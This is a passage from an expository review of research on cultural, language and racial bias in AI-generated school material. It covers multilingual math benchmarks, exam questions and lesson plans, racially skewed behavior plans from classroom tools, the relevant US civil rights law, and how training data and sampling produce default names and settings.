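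Some of the other scores are poor measures of mathematical ability. Gemma 2 9B scored only 9% on the original problems with the simplest prompt but 75% after seeing one worked example, so it had probably been failing to give its answers in the required format. Gemma 3 27B did better on the African version than on the American one when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The results for Qwen 2.5 72B are clearer. With a worked example and step-by-step reasoning, it solved 94.1% of the American problems, 92.3% of the Chinese ones and 90.3% of the Korean ones. It solved 50 fewer Korean problems than American ones, a statistically significant difference on McNemar's test no matter how many of the same problems it missed in both versions. Qwen also did best on the American originals, even though a Chinese company developed it.

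The study's example suggests memorization. Jim watches television for two hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week, which comes to 36 hours over four weeks. Mixtral 8x7B solved this version correctly. In the versions with Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin and Ken, it left out "three times a week" and answered 12 hours. Watching television is not foreign to India or Korea, and the model made the same mistake in all five versions, so it may have solved Jim's only because it had seen that version before.

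### Unfamiliar words, different customs and faulty translations

A lower score can have several causes, not all of them mistakes by the model. Karim and colleagues give examples involving an unfamiliar word and a changed family relationship. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found a translation fault in a widely used German version of GSM8K problems.

| Cause | Original problem | Changed problem | Effect on the answer |
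|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar word | A pet store has 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds; how many legs? | 5 maroodi, 2 shabeel and 10 gorgor, in an English text | 68 instead of 48, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the gorgor for a giraffe |
| Different custom | Tom gives his wife an anniversary trip | Mary gives her father-in-law a Christmas trip | 10,400 instead of 15,400, because GPT-4o counted one plane ticket |
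| Faulty translation | Every second glass costs 60% of the price | Each additional glass costs 60% of the price | For 16 glasses, 50 instead of 64, if the model solves the German text correctly |

A gorgor is a vulture, so Claude got the animal wrong, and a Somali pupil would probably notice. The error in the trip problem is less clear. An anniversary trip for a wife implies that her husband is going too, but a trip given to a father-in-law for Christmas doesn't imply that the giver is going. GPT-4o stated its assumption that Mary was buying one ticket, and a teacher might accept the answer. The study counts it as an error because the answer key is still based on a married couple travelling together.

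Units can change an answer in the same way. If a problem doesn't specify whether a recipe uses American or metric cups, pupils in two countries could correctly reach different totals. Tests that keep the original answer key mark the model wrong for any such difference.

Karim and colleagues attribute 8.5% of all errors to currencies or family relationships, but the total includes the many mistakes that models also make on the original American problems. The six adapted sets produced about 2,660 more errors than six rounds of the originals would have, and these two categories account for roughly 43% of the increase. That share may be too high, because a language model sorted the errors and labeled none in the original set as currency errors.

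### How much of the language gap remains

Errors in one test made the gap between languages look much larger than it was. Peter and colleagues at Google studied MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that professionals translated into ten languages. At first, GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French. Some French answers gave two thousand as "2.000", which the scoring program read as 2. A better program raised the French score by 10 points, and corrected questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score also rose slightly, which left a gap of 1.2 points, or three problems.

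After these corrections, accuracy in the best and worst languages differed by no more than two points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the set includes Swahili and Telugu. Smaller models still had a gap. For example, GPT OSS 20B solved 99.6% of the problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

The corrections may have gone slightly too far, making some questions easier when their translations were faithful but hard for models. When most strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini retranslate it, and they repeated this or reworded the English until models could solve it. But easier questions wouldn't explain the ten points GPT-5 gained in French from better scoring alone.

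The best recent test of settings uses Arabic. For *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) had translators translate the corrected English problems into Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. They then made a second version of each translation with local names, places, currencies and numerals. Since both versions are in Arabic, a model that has memorized the English text has less of an advantage on problems with the original setting.

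GPT-5.4 solved 89.1% of the translated problems and 89.7% of the localized ones, so local details didn't lower its accuracy. The average over all 11 models fell from 65.5% to 63.4%, mostly because of small models. Atlas-Chat 2B, for example, dropped from 25.1% to 19.9%. Atlas-Chat, Nile-Chat and Jais all had large drops on problems with local names and money, even though they are specialized in Arabic.

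Changing the currency in a problem seems to reduce accuracy more than changing the names. For the three Gemma 4 models, changing only the currency lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while changing only the names lowered it by 0.2 points. The models solved 100 problems only when the amounts were in dollars and 53 only when they were in local currency. The arithmetic is the same in either currency, so this is a real but modest weakness.

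The study gives no English scores, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4's 89% is low for these problems. The researchers also turned off the model's reasoning mode. Some translation faults may remain, since their review led to major corrections in 49.6% of the problems in Modern Standard Arabic but only 4.0% in Saudi Arabic. GPT-5.4 did worse in Saudi Arabic, which would make sense if the Saudi review had missed some faults.

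Writing problems separately in each language avoids translation. Kishanthan, Thushalika and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages*, had fluent speakers write 150 matching problems in each of English, Sinhala and Tamil, 25 for each of six types. Four models from 2024 and 2025 did about as well on basic arithmetic in all three languages, but on harder problems some did worse in Sinhala or Tamil than in English. GPT-4o solved 22 of the 25 optimization problems in English (88%) and 13 in Tamil (52%). This was the largest gap in 48 such comparisons, and DeepSeek-V3 solved nearly all of the optimization problems in every language.

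All four models lost accuracy on problems with mixed units. In one problem, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly read "2 ms" as two milliseconds in English and calculated a speed of 0.004 meters per second, but in Sinhala and Tamil it used two seconds and got 4 meters per second. A pupil who copied the Sinhala or Tamil solution would learn a wrong method, since the exercise is meant to teach unit conversion.

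For grade-school arithmetic, the strongest models have little or no accuracy gap left in the languages tested. Small models still have one, and stronger models may too on harder problems. The gap matters for schools that choose small models because they are cheap or run offline.

### Correct answers with weaker explanations

A model can give a correct answer with an explanation that a child can't follow. *Investigating Bias* (Mahran and Simbeck, 2025) compared explanations of 628 exercises based on the German mathematics curriculum for grades 2 to 10. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-plus each explained every exercise in English, German and Arabic. The exercises are single lines such as "Convert 4,289 mL to liters", with almost no setting, so the study mainly compares languages.

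Three other models then ranked the three explanations by clarity, accuracy and teaching value. No model judged its own work, and the explanations appeared in random order. The table shows how often most of the judges ranked the explanation in each language first or last; ties make up the rest.

| Language | GPT-4o-mini: best / worst | Gemini 2.5 Flash: best / worst | Qwen-plus: best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
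| English | 493 / 19 | 233 / 138 | 254 / 152 |
| German | 76 / 167 | 184 / 246 | 194 / 228 |
| Arabic | 38 / 403 | 206 / 223 | 174 / 239 |

English solutions ranked first most often for all three models. Arabic solutions usually ranked last for GPT-4o-mini, but for Gemini they ranked first more often than German ones did. When all three solutions were correct, the judges preferred those with explicit reasoning and a clear teaching structure.

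The main weakness is that only models rated the explanations, and they may favor English themselves. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1, a correct answer in one language and an incorrect answer in another. Most were more likely to choose the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When both answers were in the same language, the judges' accuracy varied less between languages in mathematics and engineering than in other subjects, so the problem may be smaller for mathematics exercises.

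*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) describes a check for language bias in which a judge compares an English answer with its Chinese translation and should usually call a tie. Mahran and Simbeck could have translated each English explanation into Arabic and had the panel rank the pair. Without that check, we can't tell whether the Arabic explanations were poor or the judges undervalued Arabic.

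Any preference the judges had for English probably doesn't explain everything, though. The panels for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini shared two of their three judges, yet English came first more than twice as often for GPT-4o-mini as for Gemini. Unless the third judge caused that difference, GPT-4o-mini's explanations were probably weaker in Arabic than in English. Gemini's more even results are much weaker evidence of a gap.

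*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models in 18 languages, including Kazakh, Amharic and Odia, and had people rate the explanations. The problems range from school level to mathematics olympiads, and the hardest count eight times as much as the easiest. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% in these languages and 16.2% in four widely used ones, so its accuracy hardly depended on the language.

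The raters checked 48 problems per language for a selection of the models. Explanations in the less widely used languages were less coherent, and most of the models often switched to English partway through. The researchers capped responses at 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and many explanations in all languages broke off before the end, but the cap can't explain the switch to English. A child who reads only Kazakh can't use an explanation in English, even if the final answer is correct.

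## Lesson plans, test questions and commercial classroom tools

A model can write a poor test even if every answer is correct, because the quality of a test also depends on which topics it covers and whom its questions describe. Most of the audits so far used prompts designed to isolate one variable. Other studies use requests a teacher might type, such as "write a lesson plan on" a given topic. Their outputs are closer to what students see, but these studies are smaller and harder to interpret.

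### Biology questions from three accounts

In *STEM item generation*, Lambert and Jones (2026) asked the free version of ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write a final exam for introductory college biology. They requested 100 multiple-choice questions in batches of 25, then another 100 with the words "culturally responsive" added to the prompt. They sent both requests from three accounts. The first was Lambert's own, which she had used for coding, editing and meal ideas, and the second was new. Lambert had prepared the third by giving it headlines, opinion pieces and phrasing from far-right news sources, so that its history would be ideologically opposite to her own.

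The biology was mostly sound, with one or two flawed questions in each account's first 100. The answer keys were worse, because C was the correct answer to 57 to 59 of the 100 ordinary questions in each of the three accounts. A student who knew no biology could score nearly 60% by always choosing C.

Adding "culturally responsive" made the questions formulaic. Each opened with a sentence of context and then asked about biology, often with little connection between the two. The last example below comes from the account with the far-right history.

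| Opening sentence | What the question asks | What the context contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "A Palestinian engineer designs green roofs to reduce city heat." | Which plant structure reduces water loss | Nothing |
| "A Chinese herbalist studies ginseng's effects on metabolism." | Which organelle is involved in energy production | Nothing |
| "An Eritrean physician researches sickle cell disease." | What advantage the sickle cell trait offers | The disease, but not malaria, which explains the advantage |
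| "In rural Ghana, people use neem as a natural pesticide." | How neem works | The subject of the question |
| "A Christian farmer rotates crops to protect soil health." | What benefit the practice offers | The crops matter, but the farmer's religion doesn't |

Lambert and Jones describe such content as tokenizing. They also found potential stereotypes, as in a genetics question about a Pakistani village with frequent cousin marriages. Better questions are hard to write because someone has to find a local practice that illustrates a topic on the syllabus. The neem question's setting matters to its answer, but that answer (neem disrupts insects' hormones) goes beyond an introductory course.

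The request also changed which biology the exam tested. The table gives the number of questions out of 100, first for the ordinary request and then for the culturally responsive one.

| Account | Cells and genetics | Animal structure and function | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert's own | 53, then 17 | 11, then 11 | 13, then 36 |
| New | 73, then 16 | 3, then 19 | 4, then 44 |
| Far-right history | 73, then 12 | 17, then 55 | 1, then 6 |

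According to Lambert, questions about ecology, farming, plants and food rose from 26% of the ordinary exam to 70% of the culturally responsive one. Five of the ordinary questions involved alleles or Punnett squares, the grids that predict inherited traits, but none of the culturally responsive questions did. A teacher who used the culturally responsive set would have tested much less of the cell biology and genetics that the course covers, which would have been a loss for students of every background.

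The third account's questions followed the same formula but represented culture differently. A quarter of its culturally responsive questions mentioned "Christian", "God", "missionary" or "church", and another 8% mentioned "patriot" or "soldier". Everyone shown working or studying was male. Lambert and Jones concluded that the set wasn't culturally responsive because it contained no minority cultures. The model had inferred the culture from the teacher's earlier conversations, which reveal little about the students taking the exam, though some American students come from churchgoing farm families and might recognize themselves in the questions.

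Account history may also have affected the ordinary questions. The third account produced four questions on sex or gender, all of which assumed a strict binary, and none on evolution. The new account produced only three on evolution, so the difference on that topic could be chance.

Each account made each request only once, so smaller differences, such as that between the new account's 55 ordinary questions about cells and the 29 from Lambert's, are hard to interpret. The religious and patriotic content is too distinctive to dismiss as chance variation. However, Lambert had given that account an extreme history, and a typical teacher's past requests probably have a weaker effect. The researchers recommend drafting questions in a new or dedicated account, which removes the influence of history but not the token openings, since the new account also produced them.

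### How test makers look for unfair questions

Companies that write standardized tests have their own definition of unfair content, which covers some of the assumptions about money in the constructed problem about Maya. *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (2024) gives luxury cruises and designer clothing as examples of such content, because they may make some test takers feel excluded. The researchers wanted to build a filter to catch these texts after a model writes them and before human reviewers see them.

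Reviewers can miss problems, especially when a question relies on a culture they don't know. Test makers therefore also analyze students' answers, using a method called differential item functioning, which compares students from two groups who have the same overall ability. Suppose 70% of such students in one group answer an arithmetic question about tipping correctly, but only 50% do in the other. The question then probably depends on something besides arithmetic.

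The IEA, which runs the international mathematics and science test TIMSS, applied this analysis to AI-written questions for 4th graders (IEA, 2025). In a field test, it mixed them with original TIMSS questions, which allowed a direct comparison. This is a better way to test whether a setting puts some students at a disadvantage than reading and judging the questions, as Lambert and Jones did. But it can't detect an offensive portrayal that doesn't affect scores. The question about cousin marriage, for example, might be equally easy for Pakistani and American students.

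### Civics lessons with few people in them

Lesson plans raise a different problem, because in history and civics the people are part of the subject. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 310 plans for the 53 standards in Massachusetts's 8th grade civics curriculum. The researchers generated the plans in August 2024 with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot.

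The team first asked ten local history teachers how they would phrase a request to a chatbot. Most suggested a broad request, and only two would have asked the chatbot to revise its first answer. The researchers therefore used two short prompts for each standard, one for a lesson plan and one for a "highly interactive" lesson plan, and accepted the first result. Neither prompt mentioned diversity, so this was an open-ended audit. Gemini produced no plans for seven standards, including those on elections and political protest. Google was restricting the chatbot's answers about elections that year.

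The researchers divided the plans into 2,230 activities and rated each on a scale by James Banks, a scholar of multicultural education:

1. Contributions: the activity mentions a notable person or a holiday.
2. Additive: it adds diverse content but leaves the main story unchanged.
3. Transformation: students study events as excluded groups experienced them.
4. Social action: students act on a social problem.

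An activity needed a specific example to get a rating, so the words "civil rights" alone were not enough. By this standard, 94% of the activities had no multicultural content. Nearly all the others were additive, and none reached the social action level. ChatGPT included multicultural content most often, in 67 of its 775 activities (9%), compared with 6% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. The paper's percentages are slightly higher, apparently because its totals exclude homework and extension activities.

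The 94% is hard to judge because the researchers did not rate any plans written by human teachers. They do cite earlier studies that found similar gaps in materials on Teachers Pay Teachers, a site where teachers sell lessons to each other. Some activities are short warm-up questions, and some standards cover topics such as the structure of local government, where a good lesson might not discuss any particular group. The plans were also generally shallow. Nearly half of the activities asked students only to remember something, which leaves little room for anyone's perspective.

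A fairer test would count only the activities for standards that clearly call for diverse content. The researchers list six such standards, including Native American influences on government and equal protection by race, gender and disability. At the average of 42 activities per standard, these six would have about 250 activities. Even if every activity with multicultural content had been written for these six standards, about 100 of the 250 would have no such content.

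Specific omissions are the best evidence because they don't require a baseline. A ChatGPT lesson plan on civil rights for race, gender and disability included no women's rights or disability activists, no landmark Supreme Court cases on these rights and no reference to the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US disability rights law. Leaving out that law makes a lesson on disability rights poor, regardless of one's views on representation.

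Other examples are weaker. The researchers criticize a lesson plan on the Declaration of Independence for using only the Declaration and Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*, but one lesson can't include every writer of the period. They also object that ChatGPT's material on political courage cited Abraham Lincoln and John F. Kennedy on civil rights without naming a Black leader, although another ChatGPT activity on the same topic included Rosa Parks.

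The only activity rated as transformation had students consider "potential future directions for civil rights activism and policy". The activity doesn't present events as any group experienced them, so even this rating seems too high.

More specific requests help somewhat. Maloy, Gattupalli and Trust (2025) found in *Whose Histories Will a GenAI Tool Generate?* that rewording prompts added African Americans and women to lessons on the Space Race, though mainly at the lower levels of Banks's scale.

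### Success stories sorted by nationality

A text can include many groups, praise all of them and still stereotype them. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, studied AI-written lessons for training online tutors. One lesson, about successful students from diverse backgrounds, described six people. The researchers listed the qualities that the text attached to each, including the following:

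| Student | Background | Qualities in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Thompson | American | Independence, leadership, creativity, empathy |
| Li Wei | Chinese | Precision, discipline, methodical work |
| Carlos Ramirez | Mexican | Talent, perseverance, discipline |
| Aisha Mohammed | Nigerian | Resilience, resourcefulness, innovation |
| Michael Jensen | German | Practicality, technical expertise, vocational training |
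| Priya Patel | Indian-American | Cultural heritage, responsibility, adaptability |

In these profiles, only the American student is credited with leadership and independence, while the Chinese student is precise and the German one is practical. The measures that Shieh and colleagues used for omission and subordination would detect little bias here, because nobody is left out or placed in a weaker role. But tutors would read these profiles and might form expectations about real students from them.

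Peng and colleagues tried to detect this pattern automatically with a word-association test, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words in context. Words used in similar ways have similar lists. The test compares lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

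The test needs two sets of words for groups of people, X and Y, and two sets of words for qualities, A and B. For each word w in the first two sets, it calculates an association score:

> s(w) = mean similarity of w to A − mean similarity of w to B

Suppose that A contains words for discipline and B contains words for creativity. If "Chinese" has an average similarity of 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, its score is 0.2, which means that the text links it more closely to discipline. The test then compares the groups:

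> effect size = (mean s of X − mean s of Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y

Finally, it averages the effect sizes from many contexts, giving more weight to the more precise ones. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Choosing the words by hand is slow and subjective, so the researchers had GPT-4o extract them. On four texts, the scores based on GPT-4o's words were close to those based on words chosen by three people, with a correlation of 0.993. This suggests that GPT-4o can replace people for this step, although four texts is a very small sample. The comparison doesn't show that the score measures bias well.

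The scores suggest that it might not. When people chose the words, the scores were −0.13, 0.04, 0.23 and −0.17, so only one text reached even the threshold for a small effect. The texts may have contained little bias. Another possible explanation is that the researchers averaged the scores of all pairs when a text had more than two groups. If one pair scores 0.6 and another −0.6, the average is zero, although both differences are substantial. A publisher would learn more from the list of qualities than from the score.

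### Behavior plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Many teachers use products built for schools instead of a general chatbot. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families and schools, assessed four of these: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated the category a moderate risk.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test for bias in the MagicSchool and Gemini tools that suggest how to handle a student's behavior. The testers used the same prompt, about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and varied the student's name. They ran it 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of Black students, divided equally between boys and girls.

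Chalkbeat reports that the plans for Black students were more punitive. For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviors, but didn't mention praise or how to respond to aggression.

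These excerpts alone don't show a punitive pattern. An immediate response can be calm, and Kareem's plan lacks detail but isn't harsh. Three plans would also differ if all three students were named Annie. The finding depends on how often each recommendation appeared in the two sets of 50, which the excerpts don't show.

Both companies told Chalkbeat that they couldn't reproduce the results. Google still turned off the Google Classroom shortcut that offered to "generate behavior intervention strategies", though this doesn't change what the model writes if a teacher types the same request. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that Google described the removal as a precaution while it evaluated the concerns.

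MagicSchool's website called its assistant "an unbiased tool to aid in decision-making for restorative practices". The company said that it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names. Leaving out names removes the cue used in this test, but it doesn't help if the teacher's description of the student reveals the same information.

### Why each plan looks reasonable

Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programs, told Prothero that when he read the plans for Black students one at a time, he thought "these model outputs are pretty good". He saw the differences only when he compared the whole set with the plans for white students.

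A teacher would miss such differences, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a tool recommends praise in 80% of its plans for white students and 60% of its plans for Black students. A single Black student's plan without praise would not establish bias, because a fifth of the white students' plans lack it too. A teacher who requests plans for four students from each group should expect praise in about three of the white students' plans and two or three of the Black students' plans, a difference of less than one plan on average.

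With 50 plans per group, the expected counts are 40 and 30, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance. In a district that writes 1,000 plans for each group, 200 more Black students than white students would get a plan without praise, and no teacher would have noticed anything odd.

The same arithmetic applies to the companies' replies. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, a second test with 50 plans per group would fail to find a statistically significant difference about four times in ten. A failure to reproduce the result is therefore informative only if the company used the same version of the model and ran many more plans than the original testers did.

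A teacher who changes the student's name and generates one more plan would learn little from comparing the two, but the company could generate thousands of plans with different names before releasing the tool. Common Sense Media advises schools not to use AI for behavior plans, partly because the tools lack the needed information about the student.

### What the assistants put into lessons

Common Sense Media also tested lesson content and found problems, some of which are visible in a single output. Chalkbeat lists lesson plans that relied on stereotypes, repeated misinformation and sanitized controversial parts of history. The assistants also failed to debunk misinformation about Haitian immigrants eating pets, according to Privacy International's short summary of the assessment, *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*. Prothero reports that MagicSchool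 produced religious images of Jesus when the testers asked it for a picture of a "thug".

These are examples of what the products can do, without a count of how often they do it. A teacher would probably reject the picture immediately, but a one-sided account is harder to notice because a fluent lesson can seem complete even when it leaves things out. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* warns that the products can present a single viewpoint as fact, and that new teachers may lack the experience to evaluate the output.

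Some harm would build up over time. Torney gives the example of a tool that simplifies texts for struggling readers. One easier text may help, but a student who gets only easier texts for a year won't progress toward the level of the class. Weissburg and colleagues found that explanations written for low-income students were simpler, which raises the same concern.

A product's overall risk rating reveals little about this kind of bias. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* rated Gemini K–12, Google's version for schools, as high risk, mainly because of inappropriate content, risks to mental health and poor boundaries. A school that wants to know whether a product treats Annie and Lakeesha alike needs the results of that specific test.

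### Federal guidance and the laws behind it

US schools now have less official advice on these problems. According to Chalkbeat, the Education Department issued AI guidelines in 2025 that didn't directly address bias. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reported on December 3 that the administration had withdrawn more than 100 of the department's guidance documents, including a Biden-era document on AI bias.

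The document was probably the one the department's Office for Civil Rights published in November 2024. It described uses of AI that could lead to a civil rights investigation, such as a program that wrongly flags essays by English learners as AI-written.

Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law, so withdrawing it doesn't repeal the law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Title IX prohibits sex discrimination in federally funded education programs. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act protect students with disabilities.

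These laws apply more clearly to a behavior plan than to a worksheet. A behavior plan determines how a school treats a particular child, and treating Lakeesha more harshly than Annie because of her race would be discrimination whether a person or a program wrote the plan. Lesson content is mostly up to states and school districts. The Title IX regulations, for example, explicitly neither require nor forbid particular textbooks or curricular materials, so a set of word problems in which only boys play football probably would not violate them.

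Even a family with a copy of its child's behavior plan would struggle to prove unequal treatment. The plan would look reasonable on its own, and the evidence would be in other children's plans, which the parents have no right to see.

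## Where the defaults come from and what changes them

An audit can show that a model keeps using the name Sarah, but not why. At least four things affect which name, food or job appears in an exercise: the text the model learned from, the later training that turned it into an assistant, the rule that picks each word, and the wording of the prompt. Most companies keep their training text secret, so the best evidence about its effects comes from small open models.

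### The mix of the training text

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied OLMo-7B, a model whose training text anyone can search. They had it complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Malaysian. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 nationalities, and did the same for clothing. Then they searched the training text for each food or garment. They counted an item as memorized for a country if an unusually large share of the documents mentioning the item linked it to that country.

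OLMo had memorized more foods and garments for countries that its training text mentions more often (correlations of 0.67 for foods and 0.54 for garments). For 65 of the 110 nationalities, it had memorized no clothing at all. It sometimes gave items from a better-documented country, such as kimonos for Koreans. Far more often, it gave generic items, such as T-shirts and chicken, which it used for at least half of all nationalities. These made up 91% of the clothing answers and 79% of the food answers. Almost all the generic garments were at least 1,000 times as common in the training text as the memorized ones.

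The kimono is a clearer error than a generic answer, which is sometimes reasonable. Someone from Trinidad probably wears T-shirts, and a model that put every Vietnamese character in an ao dai, a long tunic with trousers, would be stereotyping.

The evidence is also only correlational, since nobody retrained OLMo on a different mix of text. An earlier study with the same lead researcher, *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), found a less consistent pattern. It compared how many different items a model named for a country with how often the country and the topic appeared together in a large collection of web text. For exercise routines, more text went with more variety in Mistral 7B (a rank correlation of 0.35) but less in Llama 2 13B (−0.29). Neither model was trained on exactly that collection, which may explain the mismatch. How often text mentions a country seems to predict whether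 a model knows its customs better than it predicts how varied the model's stories will be.

### Training on example answers and preferences

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on example answers and then on judgments about which answers are better. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared open models from 2023 before and after these steps, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before this training, and 3.5 points closer to American opinion afterward. American opinion's lead over Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and its lead over Chinese opinion from 1.4 to 3.1. Its lead over German and Australian opinion didn't change significantly.

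Human raters aren't the only possible cause. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, and training on example answers may matter more than training on preferences. In another test, models had to guess a secret word from a conversation in American, Indian or Nigerian English. The accuracy gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17, mostly because of training on example answers.

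A chat model may also not pick up the preferences of its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. The reward model used to train Starling, one of the chat models, ranked almost every other country below the United States. Yet the finished chat model ranked countries much as the original Mistral model did. Ryan and colleagues conclude that rewards have little influence on topics missing from the training prompts. If the same holds for word problems, the name Sarah comes mainly from the original training text, unless developers also trained the model on similar stories.

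Newer evidence is mixed. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined whether models put a person's own preference above a cultural norm. The later training moved Llama toward the person's preference and Qwen slightly the same way, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward the norm. A school therefore can't assume that all assistants have the same cultural slant.

Preference training may also narrow what a model writes. Ryan and colleagues cite research in which this training made outputs less novel, which could help explain why names repeat. But their own tests measured opinions and comprehension, so we can't tell how much of the repetition in school stories comes from preference training.

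### How one name takes over

A model doesn't store a single next word. It calculates a probability for each candidate, and a separate rule then picks one. Suppose that in the training text, the heroine of a school story is called Sarah 40% of the time, Emily 30%, Maria 20% and Amina 10%, and that a model has learned these shares exactly. A setting called temperature, T, changes them before the draw:

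> new share of a name = p^(1/T) ÷ sum of p^(1/T) over all names

Here p is the name's original share. At a temperature of 1, the shares stay the same. At 0.5, the formula squares each share and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the expected number of stories per 1,000, rounded.

| Rule | Sarah | Emily | Maria | Amina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
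| Temperature 0.5 | 533 | 300 | 133 | 33 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 788 | 187 | 25 | 1 |
| Always the likeliest | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rule always picks the most likely name, Sarah appears in every story, even though she makes up only 40% of the data. With real prompts she would appear in nearly all of them, because a change of subject or place sometimes makes another name more likely. Some systems also discard unlikely options before drawing. If this one keeps only the most likely names that together reach 90%, it never picks Amina, even at a temperature of 1.

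Sampling can't account for all the repetition, though. OLMo produced its T-shirt examples at a temperature of 1, with only a mild cutoff for unlikely words. Sampling also only amplifies whichever name is already most likely. In the school stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, Sarah was the most common of the listed names among star students and Maria among struggling ones, so the probabilities themselves must depend on the role.

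A higher temperature adds variety. In the example, a temperature of 2 would give Sarah 325 stories and Amina 163. But it also makes every other unlikely word more likely, including a wrong number in the solution.

### Cues in the prompt

When a prompt names no country, a model may still draw on the cultures of particular countries. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, creative writing prompts without cultural details. They compared the features active inside the model with those typical of 22 countries. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%.

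The list counts England and Scotland separately from the United Kingdom and includes no country in sub-Saharan Africa, so these figures aren't shares of the world's settings. The default also varies by topic. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found that when models wrote metaphors without being given a culture, those about time and death were often closer to American ones, but some about success and freedom were closer to those of another country.

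Writing the prompt in another language doesn't reliably change the setting. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green, so the model had encoded the local fact but didn't use it until the question mentioned the country.

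One test used questions that offered an American and a local answer, such as two first names. Each question came either in English, beginning with a sentence like "I live in Turkey", or in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with no country named. Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 35 percentage points more often in English with the country named, and the larger Gemma 2 27B did so 22 points more often. A teacher in Istanbul who writes her request in Turkish without naming her country may therefore still get an American setting.

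### Markedness

A model can include a culture and still present it as an exception. Linguists call a category "marked" when speakers single it out with extra words, and "unmarked" when they treat it as the normal case. Two constructed examples are "Emily buys 3 sandwiches" and "Amina buys 3 traditional Kenyan mandazi (fried dough)". The arithmetic is the same, but only the second sentence labels and explains the food.

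In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B describe an imaginary neighbor's food, clothing, music and other tastes, 100 times per topic for each of 110 countries and regions. They counted answers that contained "traditional" or the name of the culture, and answers with an explanation in parentheses, such as "harira (a rich lentil soup)" for an Algerian neighbor. Answers about English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries had the fewest of these markers overall. For clothing, nearly all of GPT-4's answers about several African and Asian regions contained "traditional" or the name of the culture.

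That figure also counts answers that repeated the nationality, so not all of them necessarily contained the word "traditional". The prompts may also have encouraged explanations, since someone describing a foreign neighbor is probably talking to an outsider. But the prompts had the same form for every country, so they don't account for why the answers explained Algerian food more than Swedish food. In a worksheet, the explanation helps a child who has never heard of harira, but a child who eats it every week may infer that the author was writing for someone else.

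Newer work looks for the same pattern in images. Some image generators rewrite a user's request before drawing. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) treats the rewritten version of an English request that mentions no country as the default, and measures how much more detail the rewriting adds when the request specifies a culture. This matters for illustrated worksheets because a teacher may never see the rewritten request.

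*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) distinguishes templated localization, which inserts names and objects into a plot that could take place anywhere, from holistic localization, in which the culture shapes the plot and values. The small-town stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected for 236 countries fit the templated kind. Removing the word "traditional" from such a story wouldn't make it local. Counting cultural markers can detect the label attached to Amina, but it can't show that her story is otherwise the same as Emily's.

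### An attempt to find gender inside a model

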